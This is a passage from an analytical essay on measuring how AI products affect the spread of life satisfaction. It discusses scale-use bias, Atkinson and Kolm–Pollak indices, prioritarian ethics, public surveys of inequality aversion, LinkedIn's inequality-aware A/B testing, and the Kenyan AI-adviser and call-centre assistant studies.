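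These tests covered averages and regression coefficients, not spread, and the same measure gives less reassuring results for the examples above. The stretch that makes 8 count as 12 scores 0.19, about as uneven as the average respondent's scale. The mildest version, in which 8 counts as just over 9, scores only 0.06, and the stretch that reverses Product C's effect scores 0.12. A reversal also requires the large gaps to be in particular places on the scale. Respondents differed in where they put them, so their departures from even spacing would partly cancel out across a population. Still, the direction of a change in spread needs its own check.

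### If AI changes how people answer

The scale may be uneven, but so far we have assumed that people use it the same way with and without the product. AI could change how they use it. A wellbeing chatbot that asks users to rate their mood every evening, for example, might teach them to use the whole scale instead of choosing round numbers.

Barrington-Leigh (2026), in *Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality*, studied people who use only 0, 5 and 10 on the 0–10 scale. Such rounding can even put people in the wrong order, since someone whose considered answer would be 7 may say 5 while a less satisfied person says 6. Using Gallup data on about 300,000 people, Barrington-Leigh estimated that rounding inflated the standard deviation in 133 of 135 countries, by about 0.09 in the median country, and left averages almost unchanged. Correcting for rounding barely changed how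 countries ranked by standard deviation but had a larger effect on their ranking by the Cowell–Flachaire indices.

0.09 is large for a product whose real effect is likely to be hundredths of a point. If the least satisfied of our five people would say 2 after some thought but rounds it to 0, the standard deviation is 3.01. If a chatbot got this person to stop rounding, the standard deviation would fall to 2.28, a bigger drop than Product A achieves, even though nobody's life had improved. A randomised trial would not reveal the error, because the product would change how people answer only in the group that has it. Barrington-Leigh did not study AI users, so whether chatbots have this effect is unknown.

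### What an analyst can do

Analysts can begin by publishing the full distribution of answers with and without the product. If the median is the same, as it usually will be when effects are small, Allison and Foster's comparison may show whether the spread widened or narrowed without any index. Otherwise, analysts can report the standard deviation, the mean of the lowest 40%, and an index that uses only the order of the answers. Agreement between the standard deviation and the index of ordinal variation is weak evidence, since both count steps on the scale in much the same way.

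The next check is to search for the least uneven scale on which the change in spread would reverse. Kaiser and Lepinteur have published software that does this for regression coefficients. A similar search for the standard deviation is not difficult, because only the ten gaps between adjacent answers can vary. If a scale with an unevenness score below about 0.2 reverses the change, the direction of the effect remains in doubt.

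To detect changes in how people answer, researchers could ask both groups the height question at the end of the trial. Using a chatbot doesn't affect height, so if people of the same height rate their height differently in the two groups, the product has probably changed how they use the scale. This assumes that people rate their height in roughly the way they rate their lives, and Kaiser and Lepinteur cite evidence that habits of scale use carry over from one subject to another.

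## Atkinson's proposal and priority for the worse off

Product A narrows the spread of life satisfaction among the five people and Product B widens it, but B raises the average twice as much. A measure of spread can't show which product is better, because that depends on how much average wellbeing a narrower spread is worth. The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed first choosing a welfare function, which sets this trade-off, and then deriving the measure of inequality from it. His 1970 paper became the starting point for modern work on measuring inequality, as Aaberge (2017) recalls in a tribute to him.

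### From a welfare function to an index

Let social welfare be the average of u(x), where x is a person's score and

u(x) = x^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or ln x when ε = 1

A small gain for someone at x then raises welfare in proportion to 1/x^ε. Economists call ε "inequality aversion". When ε is 0, a gain counts the same no matter who receives it. When ε is 1, a gain for someone at 2 counts four times as much as the same gain for someone at 8, and when ε is 2 it counts sixteen times as much. As ε grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters.

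The next step is to find the score e that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual scores. Setting u(e) equal to the average of u(x) and solving for e gives

e = (mean of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

This is the equally distributed equivalent. At ε = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, but averaging the logarithms instead gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. If m is the ordinary mean, the Atkinson index is

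I = 1 − e/m

Without a product, our five people score 2, 5, 7, 8 and 8, with a mean of 6. These scores multiply to 4,480, and the fifth root of that is 5.37. This is about 10% below the mean, so the index at ε = 1 is 0.10. An index of 0.10 means an equal distribution with a mean 10% lower would be just as good as the actual one.

| | No product | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent at ε = 0 (the mean) | 6.00 | 6.20 | 6.40 |
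| Equivalent at ε = 0.5 | 5.71 | 6.02 | 6.04 |
| Equivalent at ε = 1 | 5.37 | 5.83 | 5.62 |
| Equivalent at ε = 2 | 4.58 | 5.40 | 4.68 |
| Atkinson index at ε = 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

B wins if ε is 0, and A wins if ε is 1. The ranking flips where the two gains are worth the same, which is where

3^(1−ε) − 2^(1−ε) = 10^(1−ε) − 8^(1−ε)

The solution is an ε of about 0.54. Both products beat having no product at every ε in the table, even though B raises the index. Anyone choosing between products should therefore compare the equivalents, not the indices.

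Other inequality measures also imply a welfare function. Multiplying the mean by one minus the Gini coefficient gives a weighted average of people's scores. Among five people, the weights are in the ratio 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, from the lowest score to the highest. By this rule, A scores 5.16 and B scores 4.88. The weights depend only on rank, so the bottom person counts nine times as much as the top person even if their scores differ by only a hundredth of a point.

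### Weighting money and weighting wellbeing

Atkinson wrote about incomes, and a positive ε applied to incomes need not reflect any concern for equality. An extra £1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so someone who only wanted to maximise total wellbeing would still give the poor person's gain more weight. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) point out that economists typically read the function this way when x is income. Income weights in government appraisal rely on the same reasoning.

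That reason doesn't apply when x is wellbeing. If all steps on the scale are equal, the point that Product A gives the least satisfied person is as large a benefit as each of the two points that Product B gives someone near the top. Giving it more weight is then purely a moral judgement. Analysts also can't apply an ε estimated from incomes to life satisfaction, because it would include the falling value of extra money as income rises, which life satisfaction scores already reflect.

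If the steps are unequal, the two reasons are again hard to separate. Someone who thinks going from 2 to 3 is a bigger improvement than going from 8 to 9 will give the first more weight even if they don't favour the worse off.

### Priority, equality and having enough

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "Priority View" to the moral judgement that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Philosophers now usually call it prioritarianism. Parfit begins with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. In the city the disabled child could get special treatment, and in a suburb the healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's wellbeing at 20 and the disabled child's at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, but a prioritarian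 may still choose the city. Atkinson's function ranks the city higher only if ε is above about 1.9, so someone who feels sure about the city is giving the worse off a lot of extra weight. Parfit would have resisted such precision, because he thought that deciding how much priority to give takes judgement, and that even in principle there are no exact differences in how well off people are.

Egalitarians, in the sense used here, think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, while prioritarians do not. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, for prioritarians, a gain for someone at 2 matters a great deal because 2 is a low score, and it would matter as much if nobody scored higher.

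Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who has developed prioritarianism into a method for assessing policies, makes the difference precise with a condition called separability. It requires that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on which option is better. Atkinson's function meets this condition, since the equation for the flip contains only the scores of the two people whom A and B affect. The Gini's welfare function violates it, because it ranks A above B when the three unaffected people score 5, 7 and 8, but B above A when all three score 10 and the person B helps therefore starts second from the bottom.

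Parfit's main argument against valuing equality in itself is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it is an improvement in one respect, even when a disaster removes it by making the better off as badly off as everyone else. Suppose a product lowers our three most satisfied people to 6 and helps nobody. At ε = 1 the Atkinson index falls from 0.10 to 0.07, so inequality has decreased, but the equivalent falls from 5.37 to 4.64. An egalitarian has to say this change is good in one respect, while a prioritarian can say it is worse and in no way better.

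Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, considered the objection forceful but not decisive, since it isn't absurd to see some good in everyone being equally badly off. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, offers egalitarians a different answer, that inequality is bad because it damages relations between people by creating stigma, letting some dominate others, and encouraging servility. This explains why inequality matters without treating a numerical gap as bad in itself. But it applies much better to money, status and power than to life satisfaction, because people rarely know each other's scores and being contented doesn't give anyone power over their neighbours.

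Egalitarians and prioritarians can use the same calculation. The equivalent equals m(1 − I), which an egalitarian can read as the average reduced for inequality and a prioritarian can read as a summary of weighted wellbeing. Both will rank the products in the same order.

A third view, sufficiency, gives special weight only to people who do not have enough. In *Equality, priority, and compassion*, Crisp (2003) objects that prioritarianism can favour small benefits to people who are already well off over larger benefits to people who are better off still. At ε = 1, for example, Atkinson's function ranks raising one person from 8 to 8.95 above raising another from 9 to 10. Neither person needs our compassion, so it is hard to see why the smaller gain should take priority. But sufficiency requires a threshold, and participants in the UK study of wellbeing inequality did not agree on one. Crisp's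 objection is mainly a reason not to take the weights near the top of the scale too seriously.

### The case against extra weights

Utilitarians think a benefit has the same value whoever receives it. On their view, Product B is better because it creates two points of satisfaction and Product A creates one. They can say that caring about everyone equally means counting everyone's gains equally.

They also have an argument from uncertainty, which Parfit illustrates with two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at 10 and the other at 80, but we don't know which is which. We can either give 10 points to whoever is worse off or 11 points to whoever is better off. Each man's expected score is 50 with the first option and 50.5 with the second. Prioritarians choose the first, although it gives both men worse prospects. Our five people are in a similar position if each is equally likely to get any of the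 five scores, since each can then expect 6.4 with B and 6.2 with A.

Parfit replies that an option can give everyone worse prospects without having a worse result for everyone. We know that one of the two men is very badly off and the second option would do nothing for him. If we knew his name, prioritarians would help him, and Parfit sees no reason why our ignorance should change what we ought to do. The reply is persuasive in the case of Tom and Ted, but it depends on someone actually losing out.

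Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue against prioritarianism by comparing a choice for one person with a choice for a group. A young woman will develop either a very severe impairment or a slight one, with equal probability. One treatment would ease the very severe impairment, letting her sit up all day, though she would still need help to move about. The other would completely cure the slight impairment. Surveys suggest that people tend to be indifferent between the two treatments, so a stranger choosing for her could reasonably be indifferent too. But if half of a large group will have the very severe impairment and the other half the slight one, it seems that we should help the first half. Prioritarianism can't explain this difference, because it gives help for a very severe impairment the same extra weight in both cases.

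Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, rejects the objection, and prioritarians have at least two ways to do so. They can insist that the stranger should favour the treatment for the worse impairment even when choosing for one person. Or they can accept that indifference is reasonable, and say that prioritarianism ranks outcomes by their moral value but doesn't settle everything about how to act on someone's behalf. An assessment of a product with millions of users concerns a group, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve also favour the worse off in groups. Their objection therefore challenges the prioritarian explanation for giving the worse off extra weight more than it challenges giving that weight. The debate continues, and O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, examines a case Otsuka discovered that prioritarians can explain and egalitarians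 seemingly can't.

### Where the scale starts

Atkinson's function works with ratios, so it treats a score of 8 as four times a score of 2. That makes sense for incomes, but life satisfaction has no natural zero, so the function faces the same objection as the Gini. If the steps were numbered from 1 to 11, A would lift someone from 3 to 4 and B would lift someone from 9 to 11, and the ranking would flip at an ε of about 0.66 instead of 0.54. An analyst with an ε of 0.6 would choose A with the first set of labels and B with the second. *Lost in Translation* (2013) describes a related problem with health scales that have a top and a bottom, where relative measures can rank populations differently depending on whether the scale counts health or the shortfall from full health.

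Scores of zero are a worse problem, because if ε is 1 or more, a single person at 0 makes the equivalent zero, no matter how many other people there are or how satisfied they are. About 3% of the world's adults put themselves on step 0 of the ladder, so in most large surveys the equivalent would be zero with or without the product. Adding a point to every score avoids this, but the amount added is arbitrary and can change which product ranks higher.

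The Kolm–Pollak function, which takes its name from the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, does not have this problem. Its equally distributed equivalent is

e = −(1/κ) × ln(mean of exp(−κx))

where κ plays the role of ε. The weight on a gain falls by the same proportion with each step up the scale, so only the differences between scores matter. At κ = 0.2, A beats B by 5.80 to 5.63. On the scale from 1 to 11, both figures are exactly one point higher. The ranking flips at a κ of about 0.11 on either scale, and a score of 0 is a number like any other.

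The Kolm–Pollak function has drawbacks too. The right κ depends on the scale, so an analyst who moved from a 0–10 scale to a 0–100 scale would have to divide it by ten. The function also protects people at the bottom less than Atkinson's does. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) ask how much one person should sacrifice so that another can receive a very large gain, and under functions of this kind a poor enough person could have to give up their whole income. Suppose two people are at 2, and a product would send one of them to 0 and the other to 10. Under Kolm–Pollak, the product counts as an improvement unless κ is above about 0.33. Under Atkinson's function with an ε of 1 or more, it never does, because a score of 0 is treated as infinitely bad. That is also why Atkinson's function breaks down in surveys. Some people always answer 0 when asked about life satisfaction, so Kolm–Pollak seems the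 safer choice there, with a separate check on who loses.

### Asking the public

The value of ε cannot be derived from philosophy, so researchers have asked the public. Layard and Oparina surveyed 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. They asked respondents to treat helping someone move from 2 to 3 on the life satisfaction scale as worth 100, and to rate each higher one-point gain from 0 to 100. The median ratings fell steadily, to 50 for a move from 8 to 9 and 49 for a move from 9 to 10. By these weights, Product A is worth 100 and Product B is worth 99.

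Fitting Atkinson's function to the answers gave an ε of 0.48, at which B ranks narrowly higher. But 21% of respondents said that the questions made no sense to them at all, and their ε was −0.10. Among those who said that the questions made complete sense, it was 0.61, at which A ranks higher. Layard and Oparina therefore suspect that 0.48 is too low. But the design may have pushed it up, because respondents could not rate any gain above the one from 2 to 3. ε was also higher among people who scored their own lives 7 (0.53) than among those who scored them 10 (0.14).

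Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used gambles instead. They asked 300 UK adults to choose, as policymakers, between giving everyone the same quality of life and a policy that would leave some people better off and others worse off. They started the risk of the worse outcome at one in two and lowered it until the participant accepted the policy, going as low as one in a million. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. Leaving aside gambles that included death, 87% were averse to inequality, and 73% were more cautious on society's behalf than with their own lives. Political views made no difference. Applied to the UK's life satisfaction scores, which averaged 7.45, the answers about society imply an equally distributed equivalent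 of between 5.69 and 6.53.

If lifting someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, Layard and Oparina calculate that lifting someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13 in these results and over 50 in their own. For Atkinson's function to match the lower figures, ε would need to be between about 1.8 and 3.3, and A would rank well ahead. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Surveys about income also find a higher ε when people choose between whole societies (1 to over 3) than when they judge transfers from richer to poorer people (0.1 to 0.5).

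Most of the other surveys are about health. In *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026) asked people to choose between two programmes for two groups, one expecting 74 years of healthy life and the other 62. The first programme would add 7 years for the healthier group and 3 for the other. The second would add 3 years for the healthier group and an amount for the less healthy group that fell from 8 years to 2 over seven questions. The point at which someone stopped choosing the second programme gives their ε, and the median was 5.36.

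About 14% of respondents kept choosing the alternative even when it gave the less healthy group nothing extra and the healthier group less. No value of ε can represent this preference, known as levelling down. Some of these respondents may not have been paying attention. Only 472 of the 1,101 participants passed all the quality checks, and the most extreme pattern, choosing the alternative every time, made up 19.8% of classifiable answers in the low-quality group, compared with 4.9% in the high-quality group.

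Elsewhere the median ε for health was 3.52 in Norway, 9.1 in the US (*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*), 10.95 in England, 13.9 in Japan and 27.16 in Australia. Several of the other studies used the design developed for the English one, *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016). These values are much larger than 0.48, mostly because healthy life expectancy varies so little in proportion. Since 74 is only 1.19 times 62, the Dutch ε of 5.36 gives the less healthy group's gains 2.6 times the weight of the healthier group's. Applied to life satisfaction, the same ε would make a point for someone at 2 worth about 1,700 points for someone at 8, whereas an ε of about 0.68 would give the person at 2 2.6 times the weight of the person at 8. Values of ε from health research are therefore unsuitable for assessing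 wellbeing.

Even for one country and one subject, the answers vary widely. Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), in *Specific Egalitarianism?*, asked people in England directly about trade-offs and had them choose a society for an imaginary grandchild. Their average estimates for income and health are between about 0.8 and 1.5, far below 10.95. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 studies, counted eight that found aversion to health inequality, two that found none and five with mixed results.

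The formulas may not fit how people think. In *Inequality Aversion in Health*, Horn, Norheim and Barra gave Norwegians two sets of choices that started from different degrees of inequality. A person's answers to both sets should have implied the same ε if Atkinson's function described their views, or the same κ if Kolm–Pollak did, but the values did not convincingly agree. An assessment of an AI product would therefore do better to publish the value of ε at which its conclusion changes than to rely on a single ε, so that readers who reject the analyst's value judgement can still use the result.

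## LinkedIn's tests of product changes for their effect on inequality

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, has used Atkinson's index to judge changes to its product. It runs A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a new version of the product while another group keeps the old one. Companies usually compare the two groups' averages. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes how LinkedIn also compared the inequality within each group, in thousands of tests over more than a year. LinkedIn measured inequality in how much people used the site, but a company could apply much of the same method to wellbeing.

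Comparing groups such as men and women is one way to look for inequality, but LinkedIn doesn't routinely collect members' race, religion, gender or age (Kahn, 2020, *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site*). The Atkinson index doesn't require such data, and it can detect gaps that nobody thought to look for.

### Comparing inequality in an A/B test

The calculation starts with a metric that LinkedIn records for every user, such as sessions (visits to the site). LinkedIn randomly assigns users to the new or the old version, computes the Atkinson index of sessions in each group, and takes the difference:

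δ = A(new) − A(old)

A positive δ means that sessions are more unequal with the new version. But two random groups always differ a little, so the analyst needs to know how large δ could be by chance alone.

The index depends on the data through only two averages, the average of x and the average of x^(1−ε). When there are many users, chance errors in both averages follow a roughly normal distribution. The delta method treats the index as a straight-line function of the two averages, which is accurate as long as the errors are small. The variance of the index then follows from the variances of the two averages and from how closely they move together. If that calculation gives σ² per user in a group of n users, the test statistic is

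z = δ / √(σ²(new)/n(new) + σ²(old)/n(old))

and a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. (The paper's own formula omits the square root, which must be a slip.)

Saint-Jacques and colleagues checked this variance formula against the bootstrap, which redraws users at random from the data, recomputes the index each time, and measures how much the results vary. With 1,000 redraws on artificial data, the bootstrap variance was up to 5% smaller than the formula's for 100 users, and within 1% of it for 10,000 or more. On real LinkedIn metrics, the two were typically within 4% of each other. The formula is much faster and accurate enough for a company with millions of users.

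Sessions suit the Atkinson index better than life satisfaction does, because they have a true zero. But *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022) points out that LinkedIn's metrics usually have a spike at zero. So ε has to stay below 1, or a single inactive member would push the index to its maximum.

### What a manager would give up for equality

To set ε, Saint-Jacques and colleagues propose asking decision-makers to imagine running a company on track for a million sessions a week, with 95% of them coming from the more active half of its users. Engineers could change the split to 70/30, but the total would fall. The decision-makers are asked for the lowest total they would accept in exchange for the more equal split.

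At that total, the two outcomes must have the same equally distributed equivalent, which determines ε. Someone who would accept as few as 900,000 sessions has an ε of about 0.22, and someone who would accept as few as 750,000 has an ε of about 0.5. An ε of 1 would mean accepting a loss of more than half the traffic. A manager might give any of these answers because they think a business with a broader base of users is safer, and not out of concern for the less active half.

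Once ε is set, a total T with an index of A has a value of T(1 − A). Saint-Jacques and colleagues interpret a 0.01 rise in the index to mean that someone with this ε would rather give up 1% of sessions than launch the feature. That is exact only if the index starts at zero. In general, if the index starts at A, the rise is as bad as losing a share of 0.01/(1 − A) of the total. For example, if half the members never visit and the other half all visit equally often, the index at ε = 0.5 is 0.5, and a 0.01 rise is as bad as losing 2% of sessions.

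The reading also assumes that total sessions stay the same. In this example, a feature that raised the index by 0.01 and total sessions by 3% would still be an improvement by the manager's standard.

### Members outside the test

Many tests include only some of a site's users. Saint-Jacques and colleagues imagine three groups of LinkedIn members, where A hardly uses the site, B uses it more, and C uses it most. A test on B and C raises B's engagement and leaves C's unchanged. Inequality falls among the members in the test, but it probably rises across the whole membership because the gap between A and B has grown.

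To estimate the effect on everyone, they scale up the new version's results as if all of B and C had it, add the actual figures for A, and compute the index. They do the same for the old version and compare the two index values.

The answer depends on how many members the test leaves out. Suppose members of A, B and C visit 1, 4 and 9 times a month, and the feature raises B's visits to 9. With ε at 0.5, the index changes as follows:

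| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Members in the test (B and C, equally large) | 0.038 | 0.000 |
| All members, if A, B and C are equally large | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| All members, if 80% are in A | 0.195 | 0.246 |

If the groups are the same size, inequality falls slightly even across the whole membership, because B catches up with C, but it clearly rises if most members are in A.

### What the tests found

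The main example is Instant Job Notifications, which alerts active job seekers to a suitable job within minutes of its posting. The feature reduced inequality in engagement and job applications. Engagement rose by 6.72% among members with low social capital and by 2.66% among those with high social capital, which here means having contacts in different circles.

However, LinkedIn multiplied these figures by a random number to keep the real ones confidential. The number came from a distribution that gives values below 0.1 about a quarter of the time and above 2.7 about a tenth of the time. The published figures therefore show the direction of the effects but almost nothing about their size. If LinkedIn used the same number for both groups, the percentage gain for less well-connected members was about two and a half times that of the other group. They could still have gained fewer extra visits,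 since they may have started from a lower level.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues think the feature helped for two reasons. Members with weaker networks were less likely to hear about these jobs from someone they knew. Some people, including women, are also less likely to apply once a job has many applicants, and the alert reached them before then.

They also report that applications became more evenly spread across job postings. This is harder to establish, because the same posting can receive applications from people who have the alerts and people who don't. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues explain in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* that a simple A/B test works for the side of a market that a company randomises, but not for the other side, whose experience depends on who got which version.

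Across the thousands of tests, changes that left the average the same often raised or lowered inequality. In one case, LinkedIn promoted a feature and did not harm the rest of the site on average, but engagement became more unequal, and the company eventually cancelled the promotion. Kahn reports that even a new background colour, or a password reset by text message instead of email, could affect some users differently from others. Faster loading and a version of the app for slow connections tended to reduce inequality.

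LinkedIn's tests are good evidence that an unchanged average doesn't prove a product is harmless, but Saint-Jacques and colleagues give only examples and don't show how often the problem occurs. If LinkedIn tested 1,000 changes that had no effect on anyone, about 50 would still appear to change inequality at the 5% significance level.

### The monthly review and later work

Every month, LinkedIn's analysts picked out the tests that had most raised or lowered inequality. They met the people behind each one to discuss whether the effect was intentional, which it often wasn't. If inequality had fallen, the team often invested more in the same approach. If it had risen, the analysts usually recommended a closer look at which groups had diverged, such as users in different countries. Saint-Jacques told Kahn that product managers had to consider inequality but did not have to reduce it. LinkedIn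 might still launch a change that helped "influencers" but hurt members with few connections.

By 2022, LinkedIn also had a platform called Every Member, which sent alerts about tests with an extreme effect on differences between groups. Friedberg and colleagues explain its statistic. For k groups, let sᵢ be group i's average divided by the sum of all the groups' averages. Then

D = k/(k − 1) × Σ (sᵢ − 1/k)²

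D is 0 if every group has the same average and 1 if all but one have an average of zero. If women view 4 jobs on average and men view 6, D is 0.04. A feature that raised these averages to 8 and 10.5 would lower D to about 0.02, even though the gap grew from 2 views to 2.5. D is a relative measure like the Gini and would have the same problem if applied to life satisfaction.

To limit false alarms, the platform divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. In simulations, it raised no false alarms and detected 74% of the real differences in effect between groups.

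One alert concerned a programme of more than 100 experiments in 2021, which aimed to increase "member value, as measured by increasing sessions". LinkedIn had kept 2% of members out of the whole programme so it could measure the combined effect. In late October and early November, members in the programme viewed more jobs and pages, but the gap between men and women widened. A search across 15 characteristics traced the difference to dormant members, among whom the programme increased visits by men and reduced visits by women. By January the difference had faded enough that it was no longer clear the two groups had responded differently. An AI company could use the same design to measure the combined effect of a year of updates whose individual effects are too small to detect.

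Alerts about groups and an index for all users can give different results. If a man and a woman swap their numbers of visits, the gap between men and women may disappear while the Atkinson index stays the same. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of measure on Twitter in 2021, using about 174,600 American users whose accounts researchers had matched to voter records. On days when likes and retweets were more unequally distributed, average gaps by gender, race and age also tended to be larger, with correlations of up to 0.61. There was no clear link for political views. These day-to-day correlations don't prove that reducing overall inequality would close the gaps.

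It is unclear whether LinkedIn still reviews the Atkinson index every month. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes equal treatment by AI systems from equity in the product as a whole, and concentrates on equal treatment. In November 2025, Fortune reported users' claims that changing their gender setting changed how many people saw their posts. LinkedIn denied using demographic information to decide what people see in its feed. According to TechCrunch's *OK, what’s going on with LinkedIn’s algo?*, the company said it uses such data only for testing, for example to check whether posts by different creators "compete on equal footing". So it still tests for some gaps between groups. The growth figures in the news are still totals, such as the user time and membership figures from Microsoft's earnings in *LinkedIn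 increases user time, members and creator ads* (Hutchinson, 2026).

*AB Testing For Inclusive and Equitable Engineering* (2021) describes a similar use of A/B tests at Microsoft, to study how inclusive Windows is.

### Why visits are a poor stand-in for wellbeing

A company could randomise which users get an AI feature, ask both groups about their life satisfaction, compare the spread of the answers, and extrapolate to all its users. It should use the Kolm–Pollak function instead of the Atkinson index, because the Kolm–Pollak function doesn't need a true zero. The delta method still works and is simpler, because the Kolm–Pollak equivalent depends on only one average, that of exp(−κx). The company would also need to ask people about trade-offs in wellbeing, since a manager's willingness to give up traffic doesn't show how much priority the least satisfied should get.

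Sessions are the part of LinkedIn's method that doesn't carry over to measuring wellbeing. Friedberg and colleagues treat them as a proxy for the value members get from the site, but sessions can rise without benefiting anyone. Saint-Jacques and colleagues found that notifications were a powerful way to reduce inequality in engagement, as expected of a feature designed to bring people back to the site. An extra visit might lead to a job, or it might only be an interruption. Many of the students in the TikTok and Instagram experiments actively used platforms they would have preferred did not exist.

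Inequality in engagement also fell when LinkedIn bundled notifications for its most active members, so that someone whose post got 55 reactions no longer received 55 separate alerts. If the active members just visited less, this is levelling down. But they may have welcomed the quiet, and session counts don't measure whether visiting less left them better or worse off.

More seriously, the people who use a product least may not be the worst off. Suppose one member has a job they like and visits LinkedIn 5 times a month, while another has been unemployed for a year and visits 20 times. At ε = 0.5, the Atkinson index of their visits is 0.10. A feature that got the employed member to visit 20 times would reduce it to zero, but the unemployed member would be no better off. Atkinson's function gives extra weight to low scores, and here the low score belongs to the employed member. Similarly, if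 an AI company ranked its users by how many messages they sent, a lonely person who talked to a chatbot all evening would count as one of the best off.

Job applications are closer to a benefit, and Instant Job Notifications also made employers more likely to respond to them. But more applications don't necessarily lead to more hiring. If the number of jobs stays the same, anyone hired because of a notification takes a job that someone else would have got, and the people who lose out may include some who never joined LinkedIn and so don't appear in its data.

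Companies rely on engagement data because they have it for every user at almost no cost, whereas surveys only cover people who answer. As a compromise, companies could survey a random sample of the treatment and control groups in some tests to see whether features that raise engagement among the least satisfied users also raise their satisfaction. If the features don't, an inequality index based on engagement can't show whether a product narrows the spread of wellbeing, however many users the company has.

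## AI advice for Kenyan businesses and AI help in a call centre

Money is more closely related to wellbeing than website visits are. In a field experiment in Kenya, an AI adviser widened the gap in sales and profits between strong and weak businesses. In a call centre study that economists often cite, an AI assistant narrowed the gap between skilled and less skilled workers. Neither study measured life satisfaction, so estimating the spread of wellbeing from their results requires a further calculation.

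### The Kenyan experiment

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (*Management Science*), Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 owners of small businesses, from poultry farms to internet cafés. They recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year.

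A randomly chosen group of 322 owners got free access, through WhatsApp, to an adviser built on GPT-4, which was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one of them. The other 318 owners got links to business training guides, which served as a placebo because few owners read such guides.

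The experiment ran from May to November 2023. The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the adviser became available and four times in the following two months or so. Each time they asked about sales and profits over the past 7 and 30 days, and they combined the answers into one index. Almost all the owners (97%) completed every survey.

The average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But among owners whose businesses had been below the median beforehand, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among owners above the median, those with the adviser may have done over 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 respectively after correcting for testing several effects at once.

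A 2024 working paper on the same experiment reported a loss of 8% and a difference of 0.27 standard deviations between the two effects. The published version reports a difference of just over 0.20. The results point in the same direction in both versions, but the published version explains them differently.

### Which advice the owners followed

An earlier draft, from February 2024, suggested that weak businesses did worse because their owners asked about harder problems, such as the near-bankruptcy of a shoe shop. The evidence was thin, with a p-value of 0.10 in the main comparison of owners. Later versions dropped the idea because further analysis found no meaningful difference between what owners of weak and strong businesses asked. A statistical model trained on owners' questions could tell the two groups apart only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. It did no better with the adviser's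 answers.

The surveys asked owners to describe recent changes to their business. Among weak businesses, 41% of owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the adviser raised this share by 12 percentage points. Among strong businesses, access had no clear effect on discounts or advertising, but owners mentioned the adviser unprompted about 10 percentage points more often and described more specific changes. One owner started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

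Otis and colleagues conclude that strong owners were better at picking useful suggestions from a mixed list, while weak owners followed generic advice that cut their margins or raised their costs. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the adviser's effects were unequal. The researchers randomised access to the adviser, not which suggestions owners followed. And 55% of strong owners without the adviser also mentioned discounts or advertising, a slightly higher share than among weak owners with it. So discounts can't be harmful in general, though they may harm a business that is already struggling. Strong owners may also have had the cash to stock a new product, in which case the difference was partly due to money rather than judgement.

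### The call centre

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents working for a large company that sells business software. The company gave them an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during their chats with customers, which agents could edit or ignore. The study was not a randomised trial, but the company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who didn't yet.

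With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, while the most skilled got slightly faster and their quality fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. (News reports often quote 14% and 34%, which come from the 2023 working paper.)

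Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best agents to everyone else. After it arrived, less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. Agents also kept some of their gains when software outages left them without suggestions, so they had probably learned something.

The study had no wage data, so it doesn't show whether the weaker agents earned more, but other results hint that their wellbeing improved. Customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer agents quit, mainly because newer ones stayed. For someone who deals with angry customers on night shifts, these changes could matter more than a small raise.

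### Why the results differ

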